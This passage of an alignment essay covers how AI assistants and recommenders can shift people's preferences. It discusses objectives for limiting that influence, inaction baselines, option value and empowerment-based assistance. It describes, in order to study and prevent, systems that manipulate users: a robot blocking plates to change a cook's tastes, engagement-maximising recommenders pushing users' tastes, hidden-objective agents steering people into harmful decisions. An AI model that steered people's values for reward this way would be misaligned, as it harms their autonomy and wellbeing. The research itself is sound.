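Many people would nonetheless judge the two cases differently. Converting Bob looks like harm, while nudging Diana might well be a favour, although Carroll and colleagues warn that it could also be paternalistic. If energised Diana and unconverted Bob are the right judges of their own cases, no general rule based only on the scores and how actions change them can handle both correctly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. With Bob starting unconverted and Diana starting tired, the system converts Bob and nudges Diana under two of the objectives, and leaves both alone under five. The eighth requires the designer to decide, before the system starts, which state of mind's scores count.

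One objection is that the scores leave out facts that make the cases different, such as that exercise is good for Diana and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they reply that it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything relevant from people, especially as scores. This seems right, but it limits what the example proves, because Bob's case and Diana's may differ in many ways that a fuller description would capture. The example still shows that comparing a person's scores before and after a change cannot distinguish lock-in from growth, however accurate the scores are.

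A designer could write a suitable rule by hand for Bob or Diana alone. But the designer of a social media feed would need to make a judgement about every hobby, travel destination and political party the feed might draw someone towards.

### Guesses that come true because the assistant acts on them

An assistant has to act while it is still learning, and its actions may change the person in the direction of its guess. The cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which doing a task makes a player enjoy it more, gives a simple way to calculate this. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much the player likes handling onions rather than delivering plates. Each onion he delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0:

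after an onion: θ becomes ½(1 + θ)

after a plate: θ becomes ½θ

In one example, a player starts at 0.2, which means he prefers plates, and an assistant assigns him tasks based on its guess about his taste.

| Assistant's guess | Start | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes onions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| He likes plates | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

After three tasks, the assistant's guess looks right, whichever guess it made. Only the guess about plates was right at the start, but an assistant that guessed onions gets no later evidence of its mistake.

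Carroll and colleagues use the game to study a robot that has an incentive to change the player's tastes. Every soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can collect more reward. A robot that maximises the reward he feels at each step therefore gains by blocking the plates until he gives up and turns to onions. Even without such an incentive, an assistant can make its own guess appear correct if it acts on the guess and then treats the player's altered taste as evidence of what he liked all along.

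The evidence about his original taste also disappears quickly. If he starts at θ₀ and delivers *n* onions, his liking for onions becomes 1 − (1 − θ₀)/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so each delivery halves the difference between two players' tastes. Two players who start at 0.1 and 0.9 are only 0.025 apart after five onions each. Alternating between onions and plates would not preserve the evidence any better, because the player ends up swinging between about 0.67 and 0.33 wherever he began. To learn his original taste, the assistant has to observe him when it has assigned him very few tasks.

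Carroll and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that a taste moves halfway with every task, and no real taste does so. But there is some evidence that choosing changes what people like. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. According to later studies it cites, this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. If so, an assistant's suggestions would most affect the people whose preferences it is least able to infer.

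One explanation is that people infer what they like partly from what they have chosen. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people tasted jams and picked a favourite. The experimenters covertly switched the jams, and participants then justified a choice they had not made. An assistant that tells the lawyer she has always preferred litigation might have a similar effect, though the experiment did not involve an assistant or a career.

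This research usually uses the free-choice paradigm, in which people choose between options and researchers measure whether their liking for those options changes. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that Chen and Risen found a serious flaw in this method and that researchers kept publishing studies that ignored it. The method could mislead because ratings are imprecise. Someone who gives two jams the same score may already like one slightly more. She could then pick that one and later rate it higher, even though choosing it didn't change how much she liked it. Researchers therefore have trouble telling whether a choice revealed a preference or created it, and so does the assistant.

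It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* recounts two early experiments with conflicting results. Frey and colleagues found that people liked books more after choosing them, and that this increase held steady over half an hour. Walster had people choose between jobs and found no change at first, a swing towards the rejected job after four minutes, a swing towards the chosen one after fifteen, and no effect after ninety. A preference that vanishes within ninety minutes is not lock-in, but an assistant can prompt the same choice every week. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis confirming that people persist with failing projects because of what they have already put into them. Short laboratory experiments do not show whether weekly repetition could make a small shift last.

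Uncertainty can even give a system a reason to change someone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can alter a person's behaviour so that she pursues a new aim. The system is almost sure that her original wants are still the ones that count, but it gives a small probability to the new aim being what she now really wants. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 per step, and she averages 0.5 if left alone. The system finds an aim so easy to satisfy that, once changed, she would score 1 by it but only 0.48 by her original wants. If it gives the new aim a 5 per cent chance of counting, changing her has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.506. That is more than 0.5, so the system changes her, although it is 95 per cent sure that this makes her slightly worse off.

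Because the system chooses the new aim, it can search for one that makes the change worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann liken this to Pascal's wager, where a large enough reward outweighs a tiny probability. Uncertainty gave the machine in the off-switch game a reason to defer, but that machine could not alter what it was unsure about.

### Few useful actions suit every candidate

A cautious assistant could list every objective the lawyer might have and act only in ways that are acceptable under all of them. Carroll and colleagues propose such a condition, called unambiguous desirability. A policy meets it only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function. They apply the condition to the different outlooks a person could come to have, but an uncertain assistant could apply it to every objective it has not ruled out.

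If an action must be acceptable under every candidate objective, adding a candidate can rule actions out but can never make another one acceptable. The more the candidates differ on which actions are acceptable, the faster the acceptable actions run out. Suppose, for example, that a given action has a 0.9 probability of being acceptable under each candidate, independently of the others. The probability that it is acceptable under all of them is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, with ten candidates and about 0.04 with thirty.

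The result depends heavily on the assumption that the candidates are independent. Nearly every version of the lawyer wants to sleep, be paid and keep her friends, so real candidates tend to approve and object together. If the thirty fell into two blocs that always agreed internally, the probability would be 0.81. An assistant can also consider many actions. Even if the candidates judge independently, the chance that at least one of twenty independent actions satisfies all thirty is about 58 per cent. But that action is likely to be bland, such as a reminder to go to bed. Candidates disagree most about the choices that would shape her career, which are the ones she wants help with.

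Kanwal and Tran object to the condition because doing nothing always satisfies it, and they expect that using it would often lead to inaction in practice. In the examples of Bob and Diana, inaction is the only policy that qualifies. For the lawyer, inaction would mean that the assistant says nothing about her career while she carries on as before, which is little help if she is already stuck.

A developer with a product to sell will probably relax the condition. If approval from 27 of the 30 candidates were enough, the chance that an action passes would rise from 4 per cent to about 65 per cent. But the three outvoted candidates may be the ones that the action permanently rules out. Suppose one of them is the version of the lawyer who would rather teach. A large majority of candidates could approve each week's plan while the plans leave her with less and less contact with anyone who might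 show her what teaching is like. The assistant may have no evidence against teaching and drop that candidate only because keeping it would make the assistant less useful.

### When there is not yet anything to learn

So far the lawyer has had an objective that the assistant does not know. For some choices she may not have one.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must decide whether to join the Free French and fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. He has a good idea of how much he could contribute and how miserable she would be without him, but he still finds neither option better. Wang argues that the choice would be hard even with perfect predictions, because the difficulty is in weighing such different values against each other. Two options are incommensurable in this sense when neither is better and they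 are not equally good.

Philosophers check for this with the small improvement test. Suppose the lawyer has no preference between partnership and teaching, and then a partner's pay rises by £2,000 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal for her, she should now prefer partnership. If she still has no preference, they were not equal, and by this test they are incommensurable.

A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, would say that one career is better for her but she cannot tell which. The test does not refute them, because a small raise would still leave her unable to tell. Wang disagrees with them but gives no argument. The dispute matters to an assistant because gathering more information could settle the lawyer's choice only if the epistemicists are right.

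Systems built to optimise have no good way to represent such a case. One common method scores each option by a weighted sum across the person's aims, so any two options are either ranked or tied. Another method lists every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Both of the lawyer's careers would be on that list, but so would many pairs of options that are easy to choose between. Wang acknowledges that a language model can describe a choice as hard, and that the argument about optimisers does not directly apply to language models.

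Benavoli and colleagues point out that when developers collect preferences to train language models, they typically show a person two answers and make her pick the better one, with no option to say that she cannot compare them. The reward model therefore learns a complete ranking of answers, even though the people who made the choices may not have had one.

Wang also argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and form a preference without learning any new fact. If the lawyer's choice is like this, an assistant that predicts her answer and starts planning around it takes away her chance to deliberate. This may be harmless for small matters, such as Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where picking at random seems fine, but choosing a career is closer to the case of Sartre's student.

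Some preferences are missing because they are still forming. The philosopher John Dewey, whom Kanwal and Tran cite, held that people develop their goals provisionally while acting, rather than choosing them in advance, and adjust them as they see the results. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the wording of the question affects their answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

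This makes asking, the natural way for an assistant to resolve its uncertainty, riskier than it seems. If the assistant asks the lawyer in her first month whether she hopes to become a partner, she may say yes because the question suggested it. Her answer is then weak evidence of what she wants, but once stored, it can guide her plans for eighteen months as firmly as a considered answer would.

### What full knowledge would not solve

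Carroll and colleagues trace the difficulty to changing preferences themselves, rather than to the uncertainty discussed above. Even when every reward function is known, they find no objective that avoids both unwelcome influence and excessive caution.

The lawyer's case supports them. Suppose an assistant knows that she will be equally glad of her career at fifty whether it steers her towards partnership or teaching, and that each of these future selves would pity the other. It cannot work out from more data which of them to help bring about. Diana's trainer is in a similar position, since it already knows all her scores.

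An all-knowing assistant would avoid several of the practical failures. It would know how the lawyer would respond to a good reason she has never heard, and so whether she is locked in. It would know that the cook's liking for onions was 0.2 before it assigned him any tasks, so it could not mistake its own influence for a discovery about him. It would also have fewer possible objectives to satisfy, because it could rule out any that the lawyer neither has nor could come to have. An uncertain assistant lacks these advantages, but even an all-knowing one would face the question of which of a person's possible outlooks should count.

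Uncertainty is also the main reason to avoid lock-in at all. Carroll and colleagues write that "there is nothing wrong" with an objective that privileges one reward function, as long as that function leads to good behaviour. If partnership were certain to be right for the lawyer, throughout her life and whatever happened, being unable to reconsider it would not keep her from a better career. If the probability is only 80 per cent, locking it in leaves a one-in-five chance that she spends her life in the wrong job and never finds out.

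A system probably can't achieve that kind of certainty. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could access a person's "true reward function", or even that one exists. To infer it from what people ordinarily say and do, a system would have to correct for every bias, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible without first assuming something about what biases people have.

Even if an assistant were certain of a person's objectives, some objections to lock-in would remain. The lawyer might want to be able to examine her life even if there were no chance of error and she would always end up endorsing it. But an assistant should be slow to treat its confidence as a reason to stop worrying about error. In the cooking game, an assistant that guessed onions has its strongest evidence after the third task, when it has caused almost all of the player's liking for onions.

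## The view that an assistant should leave a person's development as it would have been

If designers cannot say which influence on a person is good, they could build assistants that do not steer people at all. The lawyer's assistant would still draft her emails, but it would leave her wants and beliefs to develop as they would have without it. Under a looser version, the assistant could steer her when neither her present self nor any possible self would object. Either way, the designer does not have to decide whether partnership is good for her.

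Some users ask for this restraint. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others feared bias, but some of them rejected a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others a "woke/liberal" one. A designer who wanted AI to steer people only towards good values would have to take sides between them. But these respondents objected to AI that pushes a position, and might not mind an assistant that changes their minds by answering a question.

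### Influence as a departure from a baseline

An assistant must forecast the lawyer's development in order to leave it alone. Carroll and colleagues formalize the inaction baseline as a set of paths the person's cognitive state could follow, each with some probability. A system influences the person if its policy changes those probabilities. Suppose the lawyer would have a 40 per cent chance of coming to doubt partnership within two years without an assistant. An assistant that lowers the chance to 25 per cent influences her, and so does one that raises it to 60 per cent, even if she would be grateful for the doubt.

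This differs from preserving the values she started with, because those values might have changed without the assistant. If she would have lost interest in partnership anyway, an assistant that keeps her interested is influencing her.

The definition also covers accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Changing people doesn't serve that objective, but if the system's random actions happen to change them, that still counts as influence.

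### Scoring by the preferences a person would have had

One way to use the baseline is to let the person's undisturbed self do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward. For each step, the designer lists the outlooks the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, and averages their scores, weighted by their probabilities:

value of a step = sum over outlooks θ of P(θ at that step | inaction) × *R*<sub>θ</sub>(step)

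The natural shifts objective can free someone whom the initial reward objective would lock in, such as Bob after conspiracy theories have converted him. Left alone, Bob would return to his natural outlook after one step, so natural shifts scores the first step by his converted outlook and later steps by his natural one. Over three steps, showing him the theories once and then stopping scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while showing them throughout scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. The system therefore shows him the theories once more and then stops, and Bob recovers.

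Bob recovers only because he would have recovered on his own. If he would have stayed converted, every version of him in the forecast would be converted, and the system would keep showing him the theories.

The natural shifts approach also works badly for Derek, the would-be poet. If left alone, he would go on dreaming of poetry, so the system scores every step by how well it serves that ambition and pushes him into a life he hates.

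### Forbidding any change

A stricter objective, constrained real-time reward, would protect Derek. It lets the system maximise the person's scores at each moment, but only with policies that leave the probability of every path as it would have been if the system had done nothing. Pushing Derek into poetry changes his path, so the constraint rules it out.

Few useful actions meet this standard. Suppose the lawyer asks how many associates at her firm become partners, and the true figure is lower than she thought. Telling her changes her beliefs, which are part of her cognitive state, so it breaks the constraint if she would not otherwise have learned the figure. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the objective permits only inaction.

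Kanwal and Tran propose limiting an assistant's influence instead of banning it. Their "bounded influence" caps how far a person's expected preferences may move, within a given period, from what they would be under a reference policy. This could allow an honest answer about promotion rates but might rule out a year of one-sided advice. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation. Someone still has to set the cap and choose the reference policy, and they think the right choice varies with culture and a person's stage of development.

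### Acting only where no version would object

The looser version of the view, Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD objective, allows the system to influence the person. The system considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning at least as good as inaction under every outlook the person could reach. From these, it picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the set is better under one outlook and at least as good under all the others.

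In Bob's case only inaction passes, as his natural scores of 10 for inaction and −100 for conspiracy content show. Over *H* steps, inaction earns 10*H* by those scores. A plan that shows him the content on *k* of those steps earns

10(*H* − *k*) − 100*k* = 10*H* − 110*k*

which is less than 10*H* whenever *k* is at least 1. Even one exposure in a thousand steps fails, and planning further ahead does not help, because later approval from converted Bob cannot make up for natural Bob's objection.

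Converted Bob has no such veto over inaction, which the rule always allows even though he scores it at −100 a step. The rule therefore protects people from harmful acts but not from harmful neglect.

ParetoUD does permit the system to act in some cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every possible self agrees that staying undecided would be worst. The system may therefore persuade Taylor into either career. ParetoUD gives no reason to choose between them, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules might help share the benefits fairly among the possible selves.

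The condition resembles a test for nudges by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who asks whether the person agrees both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. If he asked only afterwards, Bob's conversion would pass. ParetoUD goes further by including every outlook the person could reach.

Unanimity does not guarantee that the assistant's method is decent. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, even though his own score at each moment falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about water and still misses his target. Each version of him compares being frightened with being left alone from its own fixed outlook, so no version counts becoming more anxious as a harm. Carroll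 and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can score changes of outlook directly, which might let him object.

| Objective | Bob, not yet converted | Derek | The man who wants more water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Frighten |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Frighten |

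### A trial in simulation

Researchers tried a form of this approach on simulated recommender systems before applying it to assistants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose most predictably near 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train a model that predicts how tastes would move under a new recommender.

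For a baseline, they would have liked to know how tastes develop in people who can see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they used a recommender that picks items at random. They then trained some recommenders on a penalised objective, the equally weighted sum of three measures of engagement: one based on people's current tastes, one on their initial tastes, and one on the tastes they would have had with the random recommender. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, and the sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

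| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step planning, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step planning, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term planning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement and pushed users' tastes into one region of the circle. Judged by the tastes users would have had with a random feed, the choices it led them to make were worse than nothing. With the penalty, tastes stayed closer to the baseline, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommender also did better on the sum partly because it was trained to maximise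 it.

In practice, a designer would have to rely on the learned model because users' real tastes would be unavailable. When Carroll and colleagues used the model to train and judge long-term recommenders, it estimated a sum of 15.15 for the penalised recommender and 7.17 for the unpenalised one. The true sums were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the harmful, unpenalised recommender was more than twice the true sum.

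The researchers built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from shifting users' tastes, and they warn that the results may not apply to real users. Their random-feed measure was a forerunner of the natural shifts reward, which Carroll and colleagues found inadequate in Derek's case in their 2024 analysis. Kanwal and Tran's cap uses the same idea but sets a limit instead of a penalty.

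### Taking away the reason to steer

A designer could also accept that a system will affect people and remove only its incentive to do so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Under a path-specific objective, the system scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. It still counts all the action's effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

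They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person stayed where he was, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short route. Similarly, an assistant with this kind of objective would have no reason to make the lawyer more devoted to partnership, but it could still take advantage of devotion that came from elsewhere.

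The method removes a system's incentive to influence the delicate part, but the system can still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop the drift. Some occurred even when the recommendations were random.

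This drift is a problem for path-specific objectives, because a person who comes to like whatever she does is not stable in the sense they require. It also makes a random feed a questionable baseline, because if random recommendations change people too, the resulting tastes are no more natural than any others.

### Ruts and other manipulators

The most obvious objection is that doing nothing can leave a person badly off. If the lawyer would stay in her rut without the assistant's influence, then leaving her development as it would have been keeps her locked in.

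A defender can reply that an assistant following this baseline at least makes nothing worse, and that her friends can still try to change her mind. ParetoUD would also let the assistant help if every version of her agreed that the rut was the worst outcome, as every version of Taylor does. But Taylor is undecided. If a lawyer's commitment has hardened, a version of her may count leaving the law as a loss, and that version can veto any attempt to loosen the commitment. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it easiest to help people who are not locked in.

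Other systems may also be influencing the lawyer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without being told which tactics to use. If a recruiter's agent is manipulating the lawyer in this way, then how she would have developed without her own assistant includes the effects of that manipulation. Constrained real-time reward would then forbid her assistant from warning her, because the warning would change how she develops.

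A designer could define the baseline as her development without any manipulation. That seems better, but someone must then decide which influences on her count as manipulation, and the view was meant to avoid that sort of judgement. Unanimity also has trouble here, because once the recruiter's agent has won her over, the version of her that it created can object to the warning.

### Teaching and therapy

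Some assistants are meant to change people. A year of tutoring is wasted if the student ends it believing exactly what she would have believed anyway. Carroll and colleagues accept this, which is part of why they propose ParetoUD as an alternative to objectives that rule out influence. Every version of a student may well prefer knowing algebra to not knowing it.

Farquhar and colleagues offer another way to allow teaching, since the designer chooses which parts of a person to treat as delicate. In their recommender, they protected users' preferences but let the system build users' loyalty by serving them well. A tutor could likewise aim to improve a student's algebra while having no incentive to alter her politics. Farquhar and colleagues admit that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Some subjects are also hard to separate from what the designer wants to protect, since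 a history course that teaches a student well may change her politics as a result.

Therapy is a harder case, because the client may judge the treatment from the same outlook that needs to change. A client like Charlie, who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought, may rate the treatment below inaction, and then ParetoUD forbids it. A defender could argue that a client who seeks therapy wants to change. This is persuasive if he came for help with those patterns, but his decision is weaker evidence that he wants changes he did not foresee, which therapy often brings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

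### What counts as doing nothing

All these proposals need a baseline, and a long-term assistant has several possible ones. For the lawyer, inaction could mean having no assistant, having one that never discusses her career, or having one that forgets each conversation. Carroll and colleagues note that social media researchers also use different baselines, comparing a feed with posts in reverse chronological order, with random recommendations, or with having no platform. In their own clickbait example, they count showing proper news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

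The date from which the designer measures change also matters. Suppose a cap lets the assistant move the lawyer by one point a week on a hundred-point scale of devotion to her firm. If the designer resets the baseline every Monday, the assistant could move her 78 points in eighteen months without exceeding the cap. Measuring from the day she first used the assistant prevents this, but the forecast of how she would have developed without the assistant becomes less reliable every month.

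As AI spreads, it also becomes less clear what "without the assistant" means. The lawyer's colleagues take advice from assistants, her firm may use one to assign cases, and if she gave hers up, she might switch to another company's assistant. Fewer people live without AI, so it is harder to find anyone whose life could show how she would have developed without it.

Carroll and colleagues respond that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is sensible, but it does not tell a designer how much influence is too much. A more practical reply is that a company choosing between two versions of an assistant can compare them with each other, without estimating what people would be like without AI. The company would learn which version changes people more, though both might change them a great deal.

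### Evidence that would make a baseline usable

Under this view, the designer no longer has to know what is good for the lawyer, but must know how she would have developed without the assistant. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers can only estimate it from other people.

The most direct test would randomly assign volunteers to use an assistant or go without one for several months. Before looking at the results, the researchers would forecast how the group without an assistant would change. Carroll and colleagues' model, trained on data from other recommenders, passed a test of this kind in the 2022 simulations. Its forecast of how 1,000 simulated users would develop with a random feed was similar to what happened, but real people would be much harder to forecast.

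Long randomised studies of AI use are feasible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes one that tracked participants' preferences over 20 daily sessions. Its comparisons included one between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI. Comparisons like this show how much an assistant's design matters, but measuring an inaction baseline also requires a group of people who use no assistant.

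Asking users whether an assistant has changed them is a poor way to find out. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people felt more influenced when the AI tailored its advice to their context, but noticing the influence did not seem to help them resist it. Their other ratings of the AI showed no detectable change, so ordinary satisfaction ratings would have missed the effect.

Even a good trial measures effects on groups better than effects on one person. If an assistant made half its users more devoted to their careers and the other half equally less devoted, the average would not change, so researchers would have to compare the whole spread of outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects that path-specific objectives rely on, so designers have to add assumptions or use a simulation.

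It would also help to know whether different baselines rank assistants in the same order. In the recommender simulations, all four recommenders ranked in the same order whether they were compared against users' starting tastes or their tastes under a random feed. If the same held for real assistants, whether the baseline was no assistant, an assistant without memory or an ordinary search engine, designers could use whichever was easiest to measure. Otherwise, they would first have to argue about which baseline was fair.

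## The view that an assistant should keep a person's options open

An assistant that follows a baseline has to estimate how the lawyer would have developed without it. It could instead look at what she is able to do. It may not know whether she will end up wanting partnership, teaching or something she has not yet thought of, but it can make all of them easier to reach. It can point out that a new contract has a twelve-month notice period, keep one evening a week free of work, or show her how to do a task instead of doing it for her. If it has misjudged her aims, she can still pursue her actual ones.

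### Why an unused option can be worth something

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps formally explained why someone might want more options than she will use. Suppose a woman books a restaurant today for dinner next week. If she knows she will want fish, a menu of fish and steak is worth no more to her than a menu of fish alone. If she is unsure which she will want, she may prefer the menu with both to a menu with only one.

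Kreps assumed two things about such preferences. A longer menu is never worse than a shorter one it contains, and if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them after the menu has grown makes no difference either. He proved that someone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu like this:

value of a menu = sum, over her possible tastes, of the value of the best item by that taste

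By this formula, an option adds value only if she might prefer it to everything already on the menu, so forty extra dishes that she would never order add no value.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made a related point about timing in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the owner will learn more about the land's value, comparing the expected benefits today understates the case for waiting, even if the owner does not mind risk.

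Suppose the lawyer's firm offers her a contract that ties her permanently to the partnership track. Whichever career she turns out to want is worth 10 to her, and the other is worth 2. There is a 60 per cent chance that she will want partnership and a 40 per cent chance that she will want to teach. Signing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If she waits a year, finds out what she wants and then chooses, she gets 10, minus whatever she loses by waiting. The option to wait is therefore worth 3.2, so if she loses 1 by waiting, she should still wait. The machine in the off-switch game had a similar reason to let a person decide, but here the lawyer is leaving the decision to her later self.

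The whole 3.2 comes from what she might learn. Suppose that if she did want to teach, she would recognise it within the year only with probability *f*, and would otherwise sign the contract. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10*f* + 2(1 − *f*)) − 1 = 5.8 + 3.2*f*

This is more than 6.8 only if *f* is above about 0.31. For someone who is locked in, *f* is close to zero, so she loses a year to the unsigned contract and gains nothing. Open options help a person to the extent that she can still change her mind, and someone has to protect that ability separately.

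### Measuring what a person can bring about

To calculate option value, an assistant needs a list of possible tastes and their probabilities, which is much of what it lacks. Empowerment requires neither. It measures how much a person's own actions can affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani set out the mathematics in *Empowerment* (2013). They treat the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in and her later situation coming out. Her empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information her actions could carry about what follows:

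empowerment = max *I*(actions; future state)

*I* is mutual information, the amount learned about one thing by observing another. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can produce. Someone who can produce any of eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and someone who can produce either of two has 1 bit. But a person with eight buttons that all open the same door has 0 bits. Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. If she can aim for either of two outcomes but gets the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has about 0.53 bits.

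Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish the control a person could have from the control she exercises. Potential empowerment is the most her choice of actions could affect where she ends up. Effective empowerment is how much her actions, as she actually chooses them, affect where she ends up. A hiker who could take any of eight trails to different places, but always takes the same one, has 3 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment.

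### Helping without inferring what someone wants

Computing empowerment directly requires going through every sequence of actions open to a person, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead estimate effective empowerment from experience. Their assistant observes a person's actions without inferring the reasons for them. It records each state of the environment, the actions that it and the person take, and the state a random number of steps later.

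Neural networks then learn from these records through a matching task: given a situation and a batch of later states, they have to pick out the state that really followed. By learning to do this well, they learn how much more likely each later state is after that situation than it is in general. One version of the task includes the person's action and another leaves it out. Subtracting the second estimate from the first isolates what her action contributed, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward, up to a constant that does not affect what it learns:

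reward ≈ log P(later state | situation, her action) − log P(later state | situation)

Suppose she steps left, which raises her probability of ending up at the door from 20 to 80 per cent. The ratio is 4, so the reward when she reaches the door is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her choice of action made no difference to that probability, the reward is zero. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase the total reward over time, then collects new records and updates its estimates.

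Myers and colleagues first tested this in a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks that are in the way. With two blocks, their method eventually did about as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method, but learned more slowly. On the harder versions, which had up to ten blocks, their method scored much higher than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

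They then tested it in Overcooked with a simulated cook that another program had trained to imitate people. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

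The empowering assistant beat the random assistant by between 21 and 40 per cent. The assistant that inferred rewards hardly ever did better than the random one, so the comparison with it may show only that this version of reward inference was weak. In one kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's actions more effect.

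These experiments involved no real people, and the method requires a complete view of what the person does. In a grid, the person's actions are moves, but it is much less clear what would count as the lawyer's actions, or as the resulting states, over eighteen months of her career.

### Stopping where the text becomes hard to predict

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They reason that when the next part of a program is obvious, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

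The Empower method builds its training examples from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation, which shrinks as the continuation gets longer. Empower keeps the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. If the threshold is 80 per cent and each piece is 95 per cent probable, the assistant learns to write four pieces (81 per cent) but not a fifth (77 per cent).

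The method needs no ratings from users. The training set contained 4,138 programming contest problems, each with one attempted solution by another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it. The assistant learned from these model-written programs where a program's author faces a choice.

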